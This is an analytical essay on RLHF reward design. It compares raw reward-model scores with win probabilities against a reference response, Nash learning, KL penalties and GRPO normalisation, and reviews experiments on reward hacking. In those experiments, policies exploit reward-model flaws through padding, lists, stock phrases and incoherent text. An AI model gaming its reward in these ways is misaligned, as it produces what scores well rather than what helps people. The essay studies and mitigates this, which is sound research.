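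Raw scores have the same problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two improvements that people choose equally often produce equal leads in score, so the spelling correction and the medical correction earn the same reward under either method. In theory, how often people choose a response could reveal something about how strongly they prefer it, but a single recorded choice per pair doesn't show how often they would choose it.

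Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting different data. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better one. They then compared DPO with a version that fits these amounts. On held-out pairs, the new version's error in predicting the amounts was 56% smaller than DPO's. It produced the preferred response about as often as DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when pairs were weighted by the amount (56.7% against 52.8%). The annotators only stated these amounts and never paid them.

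Payment data would undercut the case for rewarding wins. When a reward model is fitted to payments, the difference between two scores measures how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the average score from such a model finds the best policy when the data cover every pair. A sigmoid would lose the information about size, because improvements worth 5 and 50 units would receive almost the same reward, 0.993 and 1.000.

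### The result depends on the opponent

A win rate depends on the opponent, and a response that usually beats one opponent may lose to another. Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time and response B to the reference 60% of the time, but prefer B to A 80% of the time. People prefer B to both alternatives more often than not, yet a reward equal to the true probability of beating the reference gives A 0.9 and B 0.6, so training favours A.

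These preferences rank B above A and A above the reference, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the win probabilities. To match the comparisons with the reference, A must score 2.20 points above it and B only 0.41, and the Bradley-Terry model then predicts that B beats A 14% of the time. A scalar reward model therefore has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the pairs in the training data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence.

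| | People's choices | Scores fitted only to comparisons with the reference | Scores fitted equally to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats the reference | 90% | 90% | 71% |
| B beats the reference | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| B beats A | 80% | 14% | 61% |

In the last column, every individual probability is wrong, but the average win probabilities match those in people's choices, at 70% for B and 55% for A. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each response's predicted win probabilities against the responses in the reward model's training data are correct on average, even where the Bradley-Terry model is false.

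So the response with the highest raw score has the highest average win rate against those training responses. Raw scores already reward wins, but against a broad set of opponents instead of a single reference. Converting the scores in the last column to win probabilities against the reference also keeps B ahead, at 0.79 to 0.71. A gets the higher reward from an accurate pairwise judge, or from a scalar reward model trained only on comparisons with the reference. A more accurate grader can therefore lead to a worse choice if it compares each response only with the reference.

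### Circular preferences and Nash learning

Preferences can also run in a true circle, even if each person is consistent. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three people and three responses:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Z | X | Y |
| Person 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Person 3 | X | Y | Z |

Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Scores can't express this, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. A fixed reference hides this cycle, and the choice of reference alone decides which response training favours. Training favours X if the reference is Y, Y if the reference is Z, and Z if the reference is X.

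Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed opponent with the strongest one available. Its goal is the policy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In game theory, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. No opponent can beat the resulting policy more than half the time. The policy always writes B in the example with A, B and the reference, and writes X, Y and Z a third of the time each in the circular example.

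Disagreement between users is another reason to consider this approach. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number s sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that the trained policy delivers. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 10, for example, users might get only a fifth of the achievable value. Nash learning matches this limit. For large s, ordinary RLHF has at least about twice that distortion, even when the policy can move freely away from the starting policy. When it has to stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. These are worst cases,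 and the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to a policy that only has to beat one stored reference.

In practice, Nash learning needs a preference model that reads two responses and estimates which one people would prefer. At each step the policy writes one response, an alternative policy writes another, and the reward is the estimated probability that the first wins, minus 0.5. In the main version, the alternative policy is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy:

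π′(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1−m) × π₀(y|x)^m

With m = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with m = 1 it always plays against the starting policy. For values in between, the opponent improves along with the policy but more slowly.

Munos and colleagues tried several values of m on a text summarisation task and compared the results using a larger model, PaLM 2 Large. Values between 0.125 and 0.375 did best. With m = 0.125, the policy beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't tune the methods thoroughly and the two policies learned from different kinds of grader.

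The policy trained only against the starting policy beat that opponent 94.3% of the time, but the other twelve trained policies all beat the starting policy more often, and the RLHF policy did so 99.0% of the time. The twelve also beat the policy trained against the fixed opponent between 64% and 85% of the time. These head-to-head losses resemble the example with A and B, where training against one opponent produces a response that loses to others, but circular preferences can't explain why the policy was also the worst at beating the opponent it trained against. A more likely cause is that the starting policy became too easy to beat, so most rollouts earned nearly the same reward and the policy had little to learn from the differences between them.

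## Why a bounded reward could resist exploitation, and when the bound fails

Win probabilities flatten near 1, which leaves a policy little to learn from an easy opponent but is also the main reason to expect them to resist reward hacking. A rollout that exploits a flaw in the reward model may score far above any response that doesn't. Using raw scores as the reward counts every extra point in full, but a win probability barely increases once the win is nearly certain.

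### Surer wins earn less

At a centred score z with win probability p, the sigmoid has slope p(1 − p) and the logarithm of the win probability has slope 1 − p. The raw score always has slope 1.

| Centred score | Win probability | Slope of win probability | Slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
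| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

An exploit that raises a rollout's score from 5 to 50 points above the reference adds 45 to the raw score but less than 0.007 to the win probability.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the logarithm of the win probability multiplies it by about 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the tenfold shift would mostly reflect the reward model's errors.

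### What the KL penalty allows

The flattening matters because the policy has to trade reward against distance from the starting policy. For one prompt and any reward R, training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Writing R(y) as β log exp(R(y)/β) and collecting terms turns this into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, reaching zero only when π = π*. The ideal policy is therefore π*, which has the same formula as before, with R in place of the raw score.

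A limit on the reward limits how far this policy can move. The ideal policy must do at least as well on the whole objective as the starting policy, whose KL divergence from itself is zero:

average reward under π* − β × KL ≥ average reward under π₀

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards of the trained model and the reference model differ by at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most 1/β. The relative probability of two responses also can't change by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Raw scores have no such limits. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound, proportional to B/β, for rewards between 0 and B.

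Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. An ordinary one scores 2, the same as the reference, and the starting policy writes it with probability 0.9. A good one scores 4 and has probability 0.0999. An exploit scores 12 and has probability 0.0001. The formula for π* gives these results, which are calculations and not measurements from training:

| Reward | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL divergence |
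|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Raw score | 1 | 23% | 19% | 57% | 4.8 |
| Raw score | 1.15 | 44% | 28% | 29% | 2.3 |
| Win probability | 1 | 86% | 14% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| Win probability | 0.05 | 0.4% | 98.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Win probability | 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Binary win reward | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.3 |

At β = 1 the win probability keeps the exploit rare only because the policy hardly moves. The exploit leads the ordinary response by 10 points in raw score but by only 0.5 in win probability, so the same β is a much stronger penalty for the second reward. Changing the reward without changing β would therefore make the effect of staying closer to the starting policy look like an effect of the sigmoid. A fairer comparison adjusts β until both policies are equally far from the starting policy, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues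 did. In their helpfulness runs, the penalty weights ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the logarithm of the win probability.

In the example, the win probability still does better after this adjustment. At a KL divergence of 2.3, rewarding the win probability puts 98.5% on the good response and 1.1% on the exploit, while rewarding the raw score puts 28% and 29% on them. With the raw score, no choice of β puts more than about 29% on the good response.

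The protection disappears when β is small. The exploit's win probability exceeds the good response's by 0.12, and below β = 0.017 that lead is enough to overcome its rarity. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005 in their runs, which caps the KL divergence at 200, far above the divergences of about 7 and 18 in the trained policies that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues examined. A limit of 200 doesn't restrain a policy in practice, so any resistance to hacking in runs with such a small penalty has to come from something else, such as how slowly the policy learns from tiny differences in reward. Bounded preferences can dominate the KL term unless β is large enough relative to the bound, although *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* makes the common argument that only an unbounded reward can.

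A smaller β also makes modest exploits more attractive. If padding adds one point to a response that scored the same as the reference, the padded version becomes 2.4 times more likely relative to the original with raw scores and β = 1.15, and about 100 times more likely with win probabilities and β = 0.05. At these settings, the pressure to gain another point is stronger with win probabilities until a response is about 3 points ahead of the reference, and weaker after that. The sigmoid protects against responses with extreme scores but can encourage small, common flaws such as padding. This may help explain why responses roughly doubled in length in Li and colleagues' GRPO runs, even though the reward was a comparison with a reference.

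### Extreme scores and thresholds

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a more severe form of the problem, in which the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. They prove that some policies can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful than that policy.

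Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average score, for a KL divergence of only 0.08. With a threshold of a million, a similar gain requires a divergence of only 0.00015. A win probability removes this incentive to pursue rare, extreme scores, because moving 1% of the probability to any response, however high its score, adds at most 0.01 to the average reward.

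The bound has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average score instead does not solve the problem, because a few extreme responses can still easily raise that average.

Their measurements suggest that heavy tails weren't common in reward models at the time. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but a policy that wrote the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13. A bounded reward guards against heavy tails, but these results don't show that raw scores are usually heavy-tailed. The exploit in the three-response example doesn't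 need a heavy tail, only one response with a very high score that the starting policy sometimes writes.

In that example, the binary win reward resists the exploit even better than the win probability does. The good response and the exploit both earn 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value of 999 to 1, however small β is. But the binary reward doesn't train the policy to improve on a response that barely beats the reference.

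Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that if the scores measure quality correctly, the best bounded reward is a threshold that gives the maximum reward, B, to every response above it and 0 to every response below it. The best threshold is the average quality of the resulting policy's responses. The proof doesn't cover exploits, whose scores are wrong by definition. In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the threshold with a sigmoid, because small changes in score near a hard threshold flip the reward and many different responses get the same reward.

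They also tested a simpler bound, which leaves scores unchanged up to a maximum and lowers anything above it to that maximum. The tests steered a language model as it wrote, without training it. With one steering method, the average scores were 2.96 for the capped reward, 3.10 for the uncapped reward and 3.37 for the sigmoid. With another, they were 3.29, 3.26 and 3.40, respectively. These averages come from the same reward model used for steering, so they measure how well each reward raised the score but can't rule out hacking.

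### How GRPO restores small differences

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and this changes the argument. Suppose four rollouts have centred scores of −1, 0, 1 and 6, and the last is an exploit. Calculating the advantages gives:

| Reward | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | −0.93 | −0.56 | −0.19 | 1.67 |
| Win probability | −1.31 | −0.46 | 0.39 | 1.38 |
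| Binary win reward | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With raw or centred scores, the exploit raises the group's mean so much that the honest rollout that beat the reference gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. The sigmoid gives that rollout a positive advantage, although the exploit still gets the largest one.

Even without a sigmoid, GRPO limits the effect of an extreme score. In a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 1.73 for four rollouts. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives the equivalent limit, (G − 1)/√G, for the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. If the exploit led the reference by 600 points instead of 6, its advantage would rise only from 1.67 to 1.73, but the other three rollouts would all have advantages of about −0.58, and the policy would learn almost nothing about which of them was better. In this kind of group,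 the sigmoid mainly helps by keeping the rollouts that don't use the exploit distinguishable from each other.

The bound fails when all the rollouts win comfortably. With centred scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the calculation gives:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |
| Win probability minus the group's mean | −0.0015 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
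| GRPO advantage from win probability | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| GRPO advantage from centred score | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| GRPO advantage from binary win reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The win probabilities differ by less than 0.003, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.0009 makes the differences large again. If the top rollout is an exploit, training still reinforces it strongly. Raising all the scores doesn't weaken this effect. For large z, the shortfall 1 − sigmoid(z) is almost exactly exp(−z), so adding 10 to every score multiplies all the shortfalls by the same factor, which the division cancels. Scores of 16, 17, 18 and 19 therefore give the same four advantages as 6, 7, 8 and 9, unless numerical rounding or a small constant in the denominator changes the result.

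Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for large groups, dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as replacing the KL penalty weight β with βσ. In the groups above, σ is 0.27 for the first and 0.0009 for the second, so the penalty is about 300 times weaker in the second, which has already saturated. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) likewise finds that GRPO shifts the starting policy according to the standardised reward. The limit of 1/β on the KL divergence therefore doesn't apply to standard GRPO.

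In an extreme case, the size of the gap between two rewards has no effect on where training settles. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the starting policy sometimes writes each of them. Vojnovic and Yun prove that, with large groups, the policy settles where the response with the higher reward has a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, a default they cite from a popular training library, this minimum is 99.8%. An exploit that leads a good response by 0.001 in win probability therefore ends up as likely as one that leads by 10 points in raw score. Their analysis leaves out clipping and describes the policy at which training would settle, which a real run may never reach.

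Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves advantages between −0.0015 and 0.0008 in the saturated group, so the sigmoid's flattening works as intended. However, training then barely reinforces good rollouts in such a group either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that many implementations still divide by default, so if an engineer adds a sigmoid to GRPO and changes nothing else, the division will usually restore the differences that the sigmoid flattened.

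The division is also a problem for raw scores because it amplifies their noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and diversity of the trained model's responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame the same effect, which they call "illusory advantage", for reward hacking in image generators, whose pictures became oversaturated or unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. They instead reward each image with the share of the other images in its group that it beats, according to a pairwise judge. However, if the judge ranks four images consistently, the shares are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. Any benefit must therefore come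 from a judge that ranks similar images more accurately, because the method still gives small differences the same weight as large ones.

PPO has a milder version of the problem. Fu and colleagues list advantage normalisation among their PPO techniques. Implementations usually normalise over a whole batch, so if only a few prompts have saturated, their advantages stay small relative to the others. If most of the batch has saturated, normalisation magnifies the small differences again.

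### Why a threshold leaves no gradient

The binary win reward gives all four saturated rollouts a reward of 1, and GRPO sets every advantage in such a tied group to 0, as Lee, Noh and colleagues note in *Range-GRPO* (2026). The group therefore doesn't reinforce the exploit further, but the policy also can't learn from it which of the four responses is best.

*Honesty Is a Race* points out that for any reward with two values, when a group contains both wins and losses, the size of the advantages depends only on the fraction of rollouts that win. If that fraction is f, each winner's advantage is √((1 − f)/f). In a group of 16, this is 0.26 with 15 winners and 3.87, the highest possible value, with one. A binary reward therefore reinforces an exploit only weakly once most rollouts win, but as strongly as possible if the exploit is the first response to beat a difficult reference.

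### The two variance theorems

Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why win probabilities might help. They argue that large rewards make the return (the sum of the rewards still to come) vary widely, which makes the critic's predictions harder to learn and the policy's updates erratic. They support this with two theorems.

The first assumes that the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1 and that the discount γ is below 1. The return then has a variance of at most

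1 / (1 − γ)²

The proof adds up the smallest and largest possible rewards to show that the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). It then uses the rule that a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

This bound is too large to be informative about actual training. It is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1, the value Fu and colleagues used in their PPO runs. A more direct argument supports their conclusion better. The win probability is given once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and the KL terms left out, the return equals that win probability, so its variance is at most 1/4.

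Even so, low variance isn't an advantage in itself. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so for a given prompt and reference, the variance of the win probabilities is at most 1/16 that of the raw scores. Dividing every raw score by 4 also cuts the variance to 1/16, but the exploit keeps the same proportional lead over other responses. Smaller rewards may well make a critic easier to train, but the theorem doesn't separate the benefit of the sigmoid's shape from the benefit of a smaller scale. The argument about the critic also doesn't apply to GRPO, which doesn't use one.

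The second theorem concerns noise in the policy's updates. Suppose a random verdict B equals 1 with probability sigmoid(z) and 0 otherwise, as if a randomly chosen person had compared the rollout with the reference. An engineer could use B as the reward, or any other reward whose average for each response is sigmoid(z). Fu and colleagues prove that, of all these rewards, sigmoid(z) itself gives the least noisy updates. The proof splits the variance into two parts:

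variance of update = variance due to which response the policy wrote + variance due to randomness in the reward

The first part is the same for every reward in the comparison, and the second is zero only if the reward isn't random. The theorem therefore gives a sound reason to use a known win probability instead of a random verdict drawn from it. For a rollout that wins half the time, this reduces the variance of the reward by 0.25.

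The theorem compares only rewards whose average is sigmoid(z), so it doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than raw scores. The comparison also excludes the thresholded reward, which is fixed at either 0 or 1 for a given response. The same proof works for any function of the score. For example, among all rewards whose average is the raw score, the raw score itself gives the least noisy updates.

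The condition even excludes subtracting a baseline, which often makes updates much less noisy.

### Very bad responses earn almost the same

The sigmoid is as flat at the bottom as at the top. A rollout with a centred score of −5 has a win probability of 0.007, and one at −15 has a win probability of 0.0000003. If the first is an unhelpful answer and the second gives dangerous instructions, replacing the dangerous answer with the unhelpful one increases the reward by less than 0.007. In the ideal policy with β = 0.05, the reward raises the odds of the unhelpful answer over the dangerous one by only 14%, although it makes both far less likely relative to a response as good as the reference.

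Because of the flat region, training can also favour risky responses on prompts where the policy usually loses. Suppose one policy always writes a response 3 points below the reference, and another writes one 15 points below it 80% of the time and matches the reference otherwise. The first averages a win probability of 0.05 and the second 0.10, so training favours the second, even though it usually writes a much worse response. The first policy does better on raw scores, with an average centred score of −3 against −12, and on the logarithm of the win probability, with an average of −3.0 against −12.1.

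Wang, Nagpal and colleagues designed the logarithmic form to behave this way. Below the reference it is nearly a straight line, which keeps up the pressure to improve poor responses, and above the reference it flattens almost exactly as the win probability does. But it has no lower limit, and one terrible rollout can then distort a GRPO group just as an exploit does with raw scores:

| Reward | −15 | −5 | 0 | 2 |
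|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | −1.60 | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Win probability | −0.94 | −0.92 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| Log of win probability | −1.64 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

In this calculation, the dangerous and the unhelpful rollouts have almost the same win probability. Taking the logarithm separates them clearly, but it gives the unhelpful rollout a slightly positive advantage, so the update makes an answer 5 points worse than the reference a little more likely.

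## Experiments that compare raw scores with win probabilities

In Zhang and Ranganath's PPO runs, raw scores usually led to a higher win rate than win probabilities. Three other studies reported better results with win probabilities or their logarithm. They used different references, algorithms and KL penalties, so some of the benefit may come from something other than the comparison with a reference.

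### The log-sigmoid reward

In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared the logarithm of the win probability with raw scores as rewards, using Anthropic's collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They used T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, as the scalar reward model for each property. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and each PPO run lasted 20,000 steps. They trained policies on each reward with eight KL penalty weights for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting policy.

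For harmlessness, the reference response was some variant of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the experiments used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, so that the reference would be good but achievable for the policy. Two models were trained to predict the mean and standard deviation of these scores from the prompt. In a normal distribution, the 85th percentile lies 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, so a predicted mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 give a reference score of 3.04. At the start of training, about 85% of rollouts therefore score below the reference, where the log-sigmoid is steepest.

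Two models that played no part in the training evaluated the policies. One, T5-XXL, was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. A response counted as a win for helpfulness if this model scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses. The other, PaLM 2 Medium, compared each response with one from the starting policy, in both orders. By both evaluations, using the log of the win probability as the reward produced more wins than using raw scores at every KL divergence.

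Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also measured two behaviors that their reward models scored too highly. Policies trained on raw scores often formatted answers as lists, or told users to consult a therapist, lawyer or other professional. Policies trained on the log of the win probability did both much less. At equal KL divergence, their answers also received fewer very high scores, but this is weaker evidence of less reward hacking, because a reward that flattens near the top will lead to fewer high scores whether or not those scores come from exploits.

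Neither half of the method helped by itself. Subtracting the reference's score without applying the log-sigmoid left the results unchanged, as expected, because that score is a constant for each prompt and doesn't affect the ideal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using raw scores, probably because the reward then still contains each prompt's arbitrary constant.

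The logarithm also makes it easier to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses, so a sum of centred scores rates them equally. The logs of the win probabilities add up to −0.21 and −0.81, so the balanced response ranks higher. In the experiments, summing the log win probabilities did better than a weighted sum of raw scores, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling from up to 191 responses. Best-of-n sampling allows little reward hacking, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues attribute the gain there to the better combination of rewards. They attribute the much larger lead with PPO at high KL divergence to reduced hacking.

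### Win probabilities prevented a collapse but didn't raise the peak

Fu and colleagues tested the win probability itself, rather than its logarithm, against eight alternatives. In the January 2026 version of their paper, the policy, critic and reward model all started from Gemma2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. The reward model agreed with the recorded preference on about 70% of test pairs. They trained the policy with PPO on either UltraFeedback-Binarized (around 33,000 examples) or the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (43,000). By default, the reward was the average win probability against ten responses from the starting policy.

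They then measured the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as evaluator and the starting policy as opponent, so the starting policy itself scores 50%. The length-controlled version of this win rate corrects for evaluators' tendency to prefer long responses. For the UltraFeedback runs it was:

| Reward | After one epoch | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
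| Win probability | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Log of win probability | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Raw score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Raw score, standardised | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Raw score, clipped | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score from the averaged weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score with length separated out | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Score from a reward model trained to avoid large scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |

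By the end of the epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the policy trained on raw scores had stopped producing usable answers. Asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Its AlpacaEval responses were more than twice as long as the starting policy's, even though training deducted 0.01 points from the score for every token beyond 300. The policy trained on win probabilities ended the epoch with a win rate of 70.8%, and its win rate on HH-RLHF also stayed high throughout.

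The best checkpoints are a fairer test of how good a policy each reward can produce. Fu and colleagues evaluated each policy ten times per epoch and picked the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their test set. These win rates were between 69% and 72% for all nine rewards, and the rate for raw scores was one point higher than for win probabilities. An engineer who used a reliable evaluator to decide when to stop training would have got an equally good model from raw scores. Win probabilities allow a longer window for stopping, which Fu and colleagues present as the method's main practical benefit.

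Differences of a point or two mean little here. The win-probability policy's best checkpoint on the test set scored lower on AlpacaEval than its final one, 69.4% against 70.8%. The test set had only 256 examples, which gives a win rate of 70% a standard error of about 3 points. The paper's abstract overstates the lead over competing methods after one epoch. It reports a lead of at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval, but in the table win probabilities lead rescaled scores by 3.8 points with length control and 4.4 points without it.

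The log of the win probability had the highest peak in the table but fell below the starting policy by the end of the epoch. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Fu and colleagues used a much weaker KL penalty than Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. The high-scoring reference may also have contributed to the drop, because it places most early rollouts on the nearly straight part of the curve, where the reward behaves much like a raw score.

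### Which ingredient prevented the collapse

Rescaled scores performed almost as well as win probabilities after one epoch, without a sigmoid or a reference response. Rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range of scores so far. A fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced hacking, so most of the protection in the first epoch may come from limiting the reward or making it smaller. Clipping also limits the reward but failed, probably because its limits are set one standard deviation either side of the running mean and so rise with the scores.

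A smaller reward also makes the same KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.005. For small gains at a centred score of 0, using that weight with win probabilities is equivalent to using 0.02 with raw scores. The equivalent weight rises to 0.048 at a centred score of 2 and 0.28 at 4. The win-probability policy therefore trained under an effectively stronger penalty, which grew as its scores rose. Fu and colleagues' tests suggest that this matters, because raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores improved the win rate. They didn't compare policies at equal KL divergence, so we can't tell from their results whether win probabilities would beat raw scores with a well-chosen penalty. The 2024 experiments did compare policies at equal KL divergence, using the logarithm of the win probability, and still favoured the transformed reward.

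The shape of the curve matters as well as its limits. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid that they had shifted to the right:

reward = sigmoid( 3(z − 3) )

This reward also lies between 0 and 1 and uses the centred score z, but it's almost flat near z = 0 and steepest at z = 3, where its slope is about 17 times that of the win probability. The model trained on it learned slowly at first and later began reward hacking. The reward gives the most incentive to improve when scores are already well above the reference, where the reward model is less reliable.

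A single reference response worked about as well as ten, but applying the sigmoid to the raw score without a reference did much worse. The hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, also worked better with centred scores than with raw ones. These results agree with the 2024 ablation, so two research groups using different models found that the sigmoid or its logarithm needs a reference.

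Win probabilities may also have delayed hacking by slowing the rise in scores. In the runs that collapsed on raw, standardised or clipped scores, or on the log of the win probability, the collapse began when the average raw score reached about 6. With win probabilities and rescaled scores, the average stayed below that level in the first epoch. Fu and colleagues therefore extended training to two epochs for the three best methods. The policies trained on rescaled scores and on the averaged reward model deteriorated, while the win-probability policy kept a high win rate. Fu and colleagues still expect any of these methods to lead to hacking if training continues long enough.

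The sigmoid also flattens rather late for this reward model, whose win probabilities are unreliable above about 0.8. A win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.39, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.16, or 64% of its maximum. A policy therefore keeps gaining reward from higher scores after they have stopped indicating better responses.

Fu and colleagues show that the critic's loss is lower and smoother with win probabilities, and they offer this as evidence of steadier training. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss is a squared error on the reward's scale and so shrinks when the reward does. Leaving the KL terms aside, a critic that had learned nothing and always predicted 0.5 would have a loss of at most 0.25 on a win probability.

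### Hacking also occurs without a critic

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained the same model using GRPO with groups of five rollouts. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the raw score fell with it. Training on win probabilities worked slightly better than training on raw scores in the later stages. Fu and colleagues suggest that GRPO avoided reward hacking because it has no critic, which large rewards can destabilise.

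That explanation doesn't hold in general. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger open model, on raw scores from Bradley-Terry reward models. They used the group's mean score as the baseline, so there was no critic, and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Over 200 steps of 512 rollouts each, the reward-model scores kept rising while independent benchmarks rose and then fell:

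| Task | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 54.8 |

By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking in their GRPO runs, possibly because of the reward model they used and how long they trained. A policy can exploit a reward model's errors even without a critic, because those errors determine which rollouts in a group score highest.

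### Echo-N1: hacking came about 1,000 samples later

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward while developing Echo-N1, a companion chatbot from NatureSelect based on Qwen3-32B. Their scalar reward model was a fine-tuned version of WorldPM-72B. The preferred answers in its training pairs were usually longer, so it gave too much weight to length. Under both GRPO and DAPO, the policy soon learned to write the longest responses allowed.

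With raw scores as the reward, response length and reward both rose sharply at around 3,000 training samples, a sign of reward hacking. With WorldPM's win probability against a fixed reference response, this happened at around 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly. Thresholding the probability to 0 or 1 delayed hacking further but, like the other two rewards, did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues give no sample count for the thresholded run.

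They credit the delay to the reference, arguing that the policy has to write something better than a solid baseline to earn a higher reward, "rather than simply exploiting superficial correlations". But WorldPM's scores determine which response counts as better, and WorldPM has the same bias towards length with or without a reference.

The policy can learn from the win probability without beating the reference, because GRPO and DAPO compare each rollout with the others in its group. If four rollouts have centred scores of −4, −3, −2 and −1, all lose to the reference, but their advantages are −0.98, −0.68, 0.06 and 1.60. Training strongly reinforces the highest-scoring rollout, and if it scored highest because it was longest, training reinforces length.

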